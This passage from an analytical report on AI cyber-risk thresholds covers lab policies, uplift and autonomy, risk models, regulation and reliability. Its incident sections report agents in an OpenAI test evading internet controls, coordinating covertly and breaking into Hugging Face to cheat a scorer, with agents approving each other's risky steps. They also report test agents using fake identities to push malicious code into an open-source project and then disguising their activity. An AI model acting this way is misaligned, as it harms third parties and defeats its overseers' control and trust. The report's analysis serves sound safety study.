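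The appendix does not apply these criteria to cyberattacks, so readers can only infer how they exclude hacking. Two of them probably count against including it. Past cyberattacks have cost billions of dollars, but they have not come close to the "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" that Anthropic means by catastrophic risk. And people would probably notice and respond to an early wave of AI-assisted attacks, whereas they might notice an engineered disease too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), takes the argument to be that cyber risk is not catastrophic enough by itself. He says he understands this but finds the omission odd, because the company has to deal with the risk anyway.

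His criticism has some force. Cybersecurity gives as much specific reason as any field to expect AI to change the historical pattern, and Anthropic's own results for Mythos Preview are part of that reason. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out the legislation the company wants, lists cyber as one of four catastrophic risks that the rules should address. That is hard to reconcile with leaving cyber out of the company's own list, unless the two documents set different bars for "catastrophic".

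Anthropic does assess cyber ability under a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet a new state law, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. Anthropic describes the framework as a tiered system for evaluating models against several risks, including cyber offence. The company therefore sorts models by hacking ability for legal purposes, but its voluntary policy attaches no consequences to the result.

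Anthropic has acted without a threshold. It judged Mythos 5 to be a significant advance in offensive ability and, according to rud.is, kept it from general release until the safeguards for a public version were ready. A written threshold would have made the company's response more predictable. Outsiders would have known beforehand what it had promised to do, and could have objected if it did something else.

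A cyber threshold added to Anthropic's current policy would carry a weaker commitment than one written in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

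### From a threat scenario to a test

A developer can give a threshold a clear purpose by starting from an attack and working backwards. The Frontier Model Forum calls this threat modelling, a method that security teams already use to anticipate attacks. The developer picks a severe outcome, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and writes down who carries it out, what skills and money they have, and which steps they must complete. Catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' known methods, help developers avoid missing a step. So do past disasters, and the Forum gives the example of NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017.

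The developer next identifies the bottleneck, the step that now stops this attacker most often. Suppose a criminal gang must complete three steps, and succeeds at the first 90% of the time, the second 5% of the time and the third half the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2%. A model that made the first step certain would barely change this. A model that raised the second step from 5% to 80% would increase the chance of success to 36%, sixteen times what it was, so help with the second step is worth testing for. With that help, the third step would become the next bottleneck.

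The last part is a test that shows whether the model removes the bottleneck. If the gang's difficulty is writing exploits for newly disclosed flaws, testers can give the model a set of such flaws in a closed environment and count how many working exploits it produces. They also need to know what the gang could achieve with a search engine and existing tools, since only the improvement over that matters. The Forum recommends checking five kinds of task in this way:

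- planning an attack
- discovering a new zero-day
- developing complex malware
- gaining further access inside a network
- carrying out an autonomous attack on a hardened target

Few published thresholds specify a threat scenario, the bottleneck that currently limits it, a test, and the safeguards that follow. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR wrote for an imaginary developer and does not present as its own recommendation, specifies all four. In the August 2025 version, the scenario is a model that carries out damaging attacks by itself for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. The bottleneck is skilled labour, because such attacks currently take teams of skilled people. The test is whether the model can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must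 be able to protect it from most thieves, and before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced offensive abilities.

Unlike OpenAI's levels, this threshold is numerical, so two people with the same test results would probably agree about whether a model had crossed it. Its weakness is the inference from the test to the scenario. Solving an eight-hour challenge is not the same as carrying out a damaging attack, and no study has established that a model that passes half of such challenges could do the work of a criminal team. Models would also reach the threshold before long. If the length of the tasks they can manage doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, they would progress from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in about 14 months.

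Anthropic is more pessimistic about this kind of precision. It writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, and it asks developers to make a strong overall argument for safety instead. This approach leaves room for better tests as they appear, but Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

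### Uplift and autonomy

An uplift threshold is based on how much more a person can do with the model than without it. An autonomy threshold is based on what the model can do without human help. Amazon's threshold is mainly about uplift, Meta's Cyber 1 is about autonomy, and Anthropic's old definition covered both by including models that "enhance or automate" attacks.

A model can provide a great deal of uplift with very little autonomy, for example by explaining a puzzling error to an expert, who then finishes in an hour instead of a day. But a model that can carry out a whole attack from a one-sentence goal gives that ability to anyone who uses it, including beginners. Experts may gain less, because they could have done the work anyway. A model that crosses a demanding autonomy threshold will therefore usually have crossed the threshold for helping unskilled people, but a model can cross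 the second threshold without crossing the first.

Autonomy could also increase the number of attacks a group can run at once, which is otherwise limited by how many skilled people are available. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an autonomous system could work continuously against many targets. In large numbers, even mediocre attacks might overwhelm defenders who could easily handle a few.

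Testing for uplift requires human participants. In a controlled trial, some people attempt a security task with the model and others attempt it with only ordinary resources such as a search engine. Meta published an early study of this general kind in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Everyone first attempted a hacking challenge with internet access but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with internet access and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Neither the experts nor the novices completed significantly more of the attack with the model's help.

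Everyone used the model second, after some practice, which made uplift easier to find than it should have been. The lack of a clear effect is therefore fairly good evidence that this model did not help dramatically. But with 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result also does not carry over to the agents of 2026, because the participants consulted a chatbot, while these agents can run the commands themselves. With such an agent, the participant's skill matters less, and an uplift study becomes a slow and expensive test of the model. Studies with people are still useful for the parts of a crime that the model cannot do, such as choosing a victim who will pay and collecting the money without getting caught.

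Real misuse provides another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and political activists used Claude over six months, and it tries to assess how much more each could do with the model. Unlike volunteers, these attackers had real motives and targets. But the report has no comparison group of the same attackers working without Claude, and its cases include only those Anthropic caught.

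Uplift depends on the quality of a model's help as well as the amount. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards gives a lower score for capability gain when only some of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to tell which. A beginner who receives ten candidate exploits, nine of them useless, still lacks the expertise to identify the one that works. An agent that can try all ten removes this difficulty, so a good test of uplift has to include the tools a real attacker would have.

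### Putting numbers on harm

Google DeepMind's wording requires an estimate of how much harm a model would add, and none of this provides one. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. When deciding which threats to prioritise, Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected harm and sometimes reasons informally.

Quantitative risk models break the estimate into parts that people can research or guess separately. For one type of attack, a simple version is

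*H* = *N* × *A* × *P* × *L*

where *H* is the expected harm per year, *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *L* is the average loss from a success. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, that 2% succeed and that each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. Now suppose that a new model draws in 50 more gangs, doubles the number of attempts each can make and raises the success rate to 3%. The expected harm rises to $90 million. No input more than doubled, but the harm grew four and a half times.

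As the example shows, a test of one attacker can miss uplift that looks modest for each gang but may be serious across all of them. The Frontier Model Forum lists this cumulative effect among the open questions about thresholds.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, built nine more detailed models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It divided each type of attack into steps. Human experts and language models acting as experts then estimated how a given score on a hacking benchmark would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. The inputs are ranges instead of single figures, and a computer draws many combinations from them to produce a range of results. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a related method in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*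 (2026) and applied it to AI-assisted phishing. This method links the probabilities in a network, so that new evidence about one updates the others.

Models like these make assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute the success rate without rejecting everything else. They are less useful for producing a figure that a company could use as a limit, because nobody has a reliable count of criminal gangs, let alone of people who would become criminals if hacking were easier. If each of the four inputs in the simple version could be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction. For now, the models are most useful for showing which input matters most and therefore which test is worth running.

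### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is cyber offence. In an example framework based mainly on the Code, METR defines this risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems. A model can contribute by making such attacks much easier to start or much more damaging, so the definition covers both uplift and autonomy.

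The Code requires developers to set their own thresholds. They must define tiers of risk in terms of what their models can do, with at least one tier above the level their models have already reached. Each developer therefore always has a higher tier to watch for, but one can set that tier at eight-hour challenges and another at something much harder.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and, when they release a powerful new model, to describe how they followed it. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers that break their commitments face fines.

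The California statute's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the European one. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it includes a cyberattack if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack directed by a criminal who uses a model for advice seems to fall outside this part of the definition, however much the model helped. In the table's terms, California has set an autonomy threshold that also requires a minimum amount of harm, and has left uplift to the companies' own policies.

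Federal rules are less settled. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a White House order that set up a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). But in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The government has not published a threshold, so developers cannot plan for one.

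Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. The law would use compute and money to decide who must run tests, and the tests to determine which models are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar combination. This is a reasonable way to spare small firms, but a small model specially trained for security work could fall below the compute threshold and be exempt from testing.

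### Dual use and the moving baseline

Critics can object that cyber thresholds measure skills that defenders also need. A researcher who finds a flaw in a retailer's web server does the same work as an attacker until she reports it. If a company restricts a model because it is good at finding flaws, defenders may find fewer of them, leaving more for criminals to find with other tools.

A common argument is that the safeguards triggered by crossing a threshold can treat tasks differently. Anthropic sorts security requests by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. Its public model Fable 5 is meant to refuse requests for ransomware, which has little defensive use, and to help with reading logs and installing patches, which have little offensive use. Finding vulnerabilities is in between. Anthropic aimed to let Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models could also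 find, but not those that only top experts would otherwise discover. It then let every user search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1.

This works well at the extremes but does not fully answer the objection. Penetration testers do the same things as intruders, and the task alone does not show whether the system's owner has agreed to it. Anthropic therefore blocks such work in the public version and applies fewer restrictions to customers it has vetted. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small organisations may lack the staff to pass a demanding check. These organisations often have the weakest defences, so a threshold partly burdens the people it is supposed to protect. This is a stronger reason to make vetting cheap and quick than to give up thresholds, since without one the company would have to offer the same exploit writing to everyone or to no one.

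The other objection is that a threshold has no fixed meaning, because attackers' tools and defenders' systems both keep changing. A "hardened" system in 2026 has protections that one in 2020 lacked, so a model that could break into the 2020 system may fail against the 2026 one. Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found the flaw just before then would have given an attacker something nobody else had, but the same ability provides no uplift today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

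A company can always compare a new model with what is currently available, as Amazon does. This keeps the threshold relevant but allows risk to build up unnoticed. Suppose five successive models each make an attacker 20% more effective than the last, and each becomes publicly available before the next arrives. No single model seems to add much, but the fifth leaves the attacker about two and a half times as effective as at the start. Anthropic avoids this problem in its threshold for new biological weapons, where it suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. None of the cyber thresholds in the table includes a baseline date.

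Both comparisons are useful. Comparing a model with today's tools shows whether holding it back would make a difference, while comparing it with the tools available on a fixed date shows how much danger AI has added in total since then. If a company uses only the first comparison, it can truthfully report that each release was safe while attacks become steadily easier. Using only the second may lead it to restrict a model whose abilities criminals can already download.

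Definitions will still need revision as systems change, and whoever revises a threshold can also loosen it. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their definitions miss, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos 5. He would let companies relax a rule when they have good evidence, but he wants a much higher bar when a model is waiting for release.

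## What it means for a model to do security work autonomously

Several thresholds depend on how much human help a model needs. OpenAI's Critical level covers exploits that a model develops "without human intervention", Meta's Cyber 1 requires an attack automated from end to end, and California's law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Applying any of these thresholds requires first deciding what counts as help.

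Autonomy is how much of a task a model completes without human ideas, choices or corrections. A long security task requires choosing the target, coming up with ways to attack it, recognising dead ends, checking that the result is real, and approving steps that could do damage. A model may do some of these jobs while people do the rest, so asking which jobs the model did is more informative than asking whether it was autonomous.

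A model can do nearly all the work on a task and still depend on a person for the part that makes it succeed. Suppose a penetration tester, with the owner's permission, starts an agent on a retailer's web server and leaves it running overnight. By morning it has found a flaw and written an exploit. The tester chose the target and will check the exploit before she reports it, but the agent came up with the ideas and recovered from failed attempts without help. If she had looked in at midnight and told it to stop guessing passwords and read the source code, she would have supplied the most important idea, even though the agent still typed every command.

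### Automation and authorisation

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, takes the distinction between automation and autonomy from robotics. Automation means that a machine runs fixed steps. A factory robot can make the same weld thousands of times without help, but it can't handle a part its programmers didn't plan for. Similarly, a traditional vulnerability scanner goes through a website and flags whatever matches a list of known patterns. An agent, by contrast, can decide which parts of the site look promising, write a program to test one of them, and change its plan when the test fails. Mayoral-Vilches worries that customers who mistake automation for autonomy will stop supervising a tool just when it meets something unexpected, which is the kind of situation attackers look for.

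The boundary is less sharp than in the welding robot example. The systems in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge adapted to programs they had never seen but could not have taken on a new kind of task.

Authorisation is what a model is allowed to do, and it can vary independently of autonomy. For example, a ten-line script may have permission to disconnect a whole network, while a very capable agent may need approval to open a file. A company can change an agent's permissions in a minute without changing the agent's abilities. If an agent pauses for approval 20 times during an attack and a person clicks "yes" each time without reading, that person was involved at every stage but contributed nothing to how the attack was carried out.

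Permission also differs from access, which is what an agent can reach. Testers may connect an agent to the internet so that it can download tools, without meaning to let it contact strangers. Two of the July 2026 incidents began with agents that could reach more than anyone had meant them to use.

### Scales of autonomy

Mayoral-Vilches proposes six levels, adapted from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars.

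| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No tools | Nothing | Everything, by hand |
| 1: Manual tools | Runs single commands | Make every decision |
| 2: Assisted by a language model | Suggests plans and writes code | Supervise and carry out every action |
| 3: Semi-automated | Scans, exploits and reports in well-defined scenarios | Handle unusual cases, check findings and plan repairs |
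| 4: Cybersecurity AI | Plans, scans, exploits and suggests repairs | Oversee the work and help in complex scenarios |
| 5: Autonomous | Every security task, in all conditions | Nothing |

In June 2025 Mayoral-Vilches placed the most advanced systems at Levels 3 and 4, and he thought Level 5 might never be more than a goal for researchers. His main example was XBOW, the agent that topped HackerOne's US leaderboard that month. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its reports before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. For Mayoral-Vilches, a system is not at Level 5 if a person can veto its results, even after it has finished. He has a stake in the argument, since he helps to develop CAI, another security agent, which he describes as aiming for Level 4.

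The veto rule is useful to a customer, who needs to know that people reviewed XBOW's results. But it is seriously flawed as a measure of ability, because XBOW could move up the scale without improving if HackerOne dropped its policy. Ability should be measured by how often the reviewers found something wrong, since the agent needed them if they rejected half its reports but not if they approved every one.

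The scale also combines how many kinds of work a system can do with how little supervision it needs. Defenders care about both, but attackers don't need a model to suggest repairs, so a model that could break into systems without supervision but couldn't repair them would be more dangerous than its level implied. Level 5 requires success at every kind of work in all conditions, so a model could do enormous harm long before reaching it.

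Other scales use the same words differently. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) describes a progression from manual work through "assisted" and "augmented" intelligence to full autonomy, and judges systems by how well they adapt, how independently they solve problems and how much people intervene. *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) describes four phases of maturity, but it is about the autonomy of the people being defended. In its final phase, users can protect themselves by setting strategies that their tools carry out automatically, in what the paper calls a "man-machine symbiosis". A claim that a product has reached "full autonomy" is therefore meaningless unless the seller specifies the scale, since people have left the process in the first but still direct it in the second.

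### Which parts of an attack need judgement

None of these scales shows which stages of an attack are hard to hand over to a model. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels*, written in late 2024 and updated in May 2025, approaches this question by dividing an attacker's skills into two groups. Narrow technical skills, such as finding a vulnerability, building an exploit and using it to get into a system, have a definite goal and a clear test of success. Broad agentic skills are for open-ended work that draws on many kinds of information, such as researching a person to write them a convincing phishing email, choosing whom to hold to ransom, keeping up a deceptive conversation and laundering the proceeds.

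An agent can work more autonomously on tasks where it can check its own results. An exploit either runs or fails, so an agent can try hundreds of versions and discard the failures without human supervision. A phishing email can only really be tested on the victim, and a clumsy attempt may put the victim on guard. Until models have good judgement about people, an attacker who wants results from broad tasks such as phishing has to supply some of that judgement.

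The institute expected narrow skills to need little strategy or extended reasoning, "except at the most advanced skill levels". That exception has turned out to be important, because building an exploit for a modern browser is a narrow task by this definition but still takes many hours of choosing what to try next. The institute also judged in May 2025 that no AI system could yet carry out a long series of actions in a messy environment reliably enough to have a major impact on cybersecurity, but that judgement was out of date within months.

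### Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that when researchers use agents to look for vulnerabilities, a person normally directs the search, shares what they already know, points out a promising part of the target and stops the agent from following dead ends. A success then shows what the person and the agent can do together. To test what Astra could do alone, OpenAI had its experts supervise only for safety and to confirm results. They could not give the model ideas or expert knowledge, or influence the direction of its research.

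The targets were real, widely used programs with strong protections, including a browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI has not named them because some copies may still be unpatched. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, prebuilt copies of the program and common research tools. It worked in OpenAI's standard coding scaffold with web access, and could delegate parts of the task to as many as 64 subagents, which are further copies of a model.

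In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

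In the operating-system test, Astra again found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Within 12 hours it had a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI then had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers.

The subagents make the hours hard to compare with human work. If all 64 had worked throughout the first 29 hours, they would have put in a total of 1,856 hours, about as many as a full-time employee works in a year. The true figure may be much lower. A human research leader would otherwise have had to divide the work among them, so using subagents is evidence of autonomy as well as a source of speed.

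It is less obvious whether the experts' request counts as human intervention. They told Astra that its exploit worked only against a weaker version of the browser, which it had either not found out or not acted on. They also decided that the task wasn't finished. Without them, the test would have ended with an attack that presumably failed against the browsers people use.

On the other hand, the experts did not tell Astra how to get past the protections that had been missing, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they supplied any idea it used in the next 12 hours. They were probably correcting a mistake in their own test rather than one of Astra's, since OpenAI had provided copies of the target at the start. The correction also didn't require expertise, because a criminal with no training who tried the exploit on an ordinary computer would have seen it fail and could have typed the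 same request.

The request was an intervention, but the human contributed only by checking the result. This hardly affects whether Astra could give an unskilled person this ability. It matters more for what an agent would achieve with nobody there, because this one had stopped at an exploit for the wrong version. The later success also can't count as a separate 12-hour attack, since Astra started with a working exploit. The fairest description is a single attack that took 41 hours and one human correction. The operating-system test is clearer evidence of autonomy because OpenAI reports no correction there. Each test produced one success, which shows that Astra can do such work but not how often it would succeed.

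OpenAI's wording on this point has shifted slightly. *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that the model had reached the Critical level, explains "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step". The browser test easily meets the newer wording, but it meets "without human intervention" only if asking for another attempt doesn't count as intervention.

### An espionage campaign with people at both ends

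In laboratory tests, experts decide in advance which tasks to leave to the model, while criminals and spies can divide the work however they like. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

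Those few decisions included most of what makes an attack dangerous. The operators chose the victims, approved the move from looking around to breaking in, and decided what to steal. They also had reason to keep checking Claude's work, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attack was around Level 3 or 4 on Mayoral-Vilches's scale.

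The figure of 80% to 90% measures labour more than autonomy. A group that had needed ten skilled people might now need one or two, which is a large change for defenders even if the model never chose a target. The figure provides little evidence of what the model would have done without the operators. Anthropic also saw the campaign through its own service, so it could not observe everything the operators did elsewhere.

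### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents chose a victim themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in an internal test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A smaller number were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber safeguards reduced.

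The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Each agent had instructions to use only one particular flaw. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because that flaw could not be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

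Each agent was meant to work alone, but some discovered that they could leave messages for others through a shared service. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that later took part in the attack.

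The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they were looking for a way to cheat because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold clues to how the scorer worked. One agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents ran experiments to learn something for the group, even though this was likely to ruin their own chances.

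No person chose the target or supplied the plan. Agents also took over approving risky steps. OpenAI describes one that stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. This resembled the approval steps companies build into their products, but the approving agent had no authority to give permission. A few agents refused to take part, but among those that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

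In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security company Recorded Future places the incident at the top of its own autonomy scale, but considers the lack of monitoring a greater concern than the autonomy. This is a fair criticism. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. People could have intervened, so by Mayoral-Vilches's rule there was still a human veto, but they did not use it because they had not understood what they were seeing.

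OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and concludes that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. The evidence supports this. Agents got into real production systems, and OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. But the report goes too far in saying that the group "successfully completed its objectives". METR's investigators found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, the end of the period they studied. The agents were trying to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers days earlier and received full marks.

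There are other reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets that let them run for days, which few criminals could afford. It had also trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, so it had encouraged the general behaviour, though it had not asked for this use of it. METR's investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and they warn that this reliance may have made the group look cleverer and better coordinated than it was.

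### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller incident of its own on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and in one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Many of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such actions would occur elsewhere.

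In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, though it says that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI had not prohibited it because it assumed that models with safety training would not need the instruction. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. The developers' cyber safeguards were also switched off. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the fault explains only part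 of the behaviour.

In this incident, the agent researched strangers and kept up a deception without being asked, which are among the skills Golden Gate Institute called broad and agentic. After someone publicly challenged its proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, but it still failed. An agent can act autonomously and still choose badly, because autonomy describes who made the choices. AISI says it doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that the people were real, which matters for judging their intentions but doesn't change who was in control.

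### What people still contributed

The four cases divide the work differently.

| Case | Choice of target | Ideas and changes of course | Checking the result | Approval of risky steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | People | Mostly the model | People | People |
| Astra's browser attack | OpenAI | Astra | Experts, who found that the target was too weak | None reported, though experts supervised for safety |
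| Hugging Face | Agents | Agents | Agents, relying on a false belief about the scorer | Other agents |
| AISI's tests | Agents, outside the assigned range | Agents | A maintainer, who rejected the code | Nobody |

By the summer of 2026, models could supply their own ideas for a long attack and recover from failures. They were weaker at verifying whether they had achieved their goal. Claude reported passwords that did not work, Astra stopped at an exploit for the wrong version of a browser, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. A threshold based only on whether a person "guided" the attack would miss this weakness, because a person who only checks the result at the end may still determine whether the attack succeeds.

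A more autonomous model will not necessarily exceed its authority more often. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks and placed forbidden systems nearby as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of trials without its production safeguards, and Astra, the more capable of the two, never did. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in such tests may still misbehave in other settings, especially as it may recognise that it is being tested. Instructions also affect how a model behaves. In a related test, OpenAI found that putting a model in the ordinary ChatGPT scaffold, with its usual instructions, could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. The model's abilities were the same in both settings, so a low rate of unauthorised attacks is not evidence that a model falls below an autonomy threshold.

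## How reliability is defined and measured

Astra's single successes against a browser and an operating system are little evidence that it is reliable. Reliability is how often a model succeeds at the same kind of task under stated conditions, such as a particular scaffold and token budget. The same model can look excellent by one measure of reliability and poor by another.

### One attempt, several attempts, every attempt

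The basic quantity is *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so if a model tries *k* times, all its attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and the chance that every attempt succeeds is

*p*^*k*

Suppose a model's chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is 0.6, and it tries three times. It has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936) but only a 22% chance of succeeding all three times (0.6³ = 0.216). The first figure matters to an intruder who needs only one way into a network, and the second to a hospital that wants an agent to update three servers without breaking any of them.

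Both formulas hold only if every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. These conditions can be far from true without the benchmark average showing it. For example, a model that always solves six puzzles out of ten and never solves the other four averages 60%, but extra attempts don't improve its results. Its chance of solving a randomly chosen puzzle at least once in three attempts is 60%, and so is its chance of solving it all three times.

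Real models fall between these extremes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a simple job, adding comments to ten files, that took the software's maintainers less than five minutes. Models failed at it in all 30 runs. The models in HardSecBench similarly kept repeating the same weaknesses.

Reliability is also hard to measure from a small number of runs. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version that the AI Security Institute tested later completed it in 6 of 10. Chance could explain much of the difference, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would get three or fewer successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed a second range, which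 no model had done before.

By December 2026 the results looked much more consistent. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in all 12 runs, and that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. Twelve successes in 12 runs do not establish near-perfect reliability, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of that result (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). All 12 runs were also on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of the model's reliability on other networks than on that one. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 excludes unfinished runs, although an attacker whose run broke down would have had to start again.

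### Why long tasks are demanding

Finishing a long task is like succeeding on every one of *k* attempts, where each attempt is a step of the task. If a task has 32 steps, each succeeding independently with the same probability *s*, and the agent cannot repair errors, its chance of finishing is *s*³². To finish 60% of the time, as the newer Mythos Preview did, an agent would need *s* to be about 98.4%, the 32nd root of 0.6.

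| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Even an agent that gets nine steps in ten right would almost never finish the task. The table also shows how a small improvement can look like a sudden breakthrough. The earlier version's 3 successes in 10 correspond to a success rate of about 96.3% per step, so a gain of two percentage points per step would double how often the model finished.

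Real agents violate all three assumptions. They can repair errors, which makes long tasks easier than they appear in the table. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of steps but always notices a failure and gets one more try, with the same chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 99%, because both tries fail only 1% of the time, and its chance of finishing rises from 3% to 72%. Much of the progress in agents has come from better error recovery. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause and found that an early version of GPT-4 had repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later o1 model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early.

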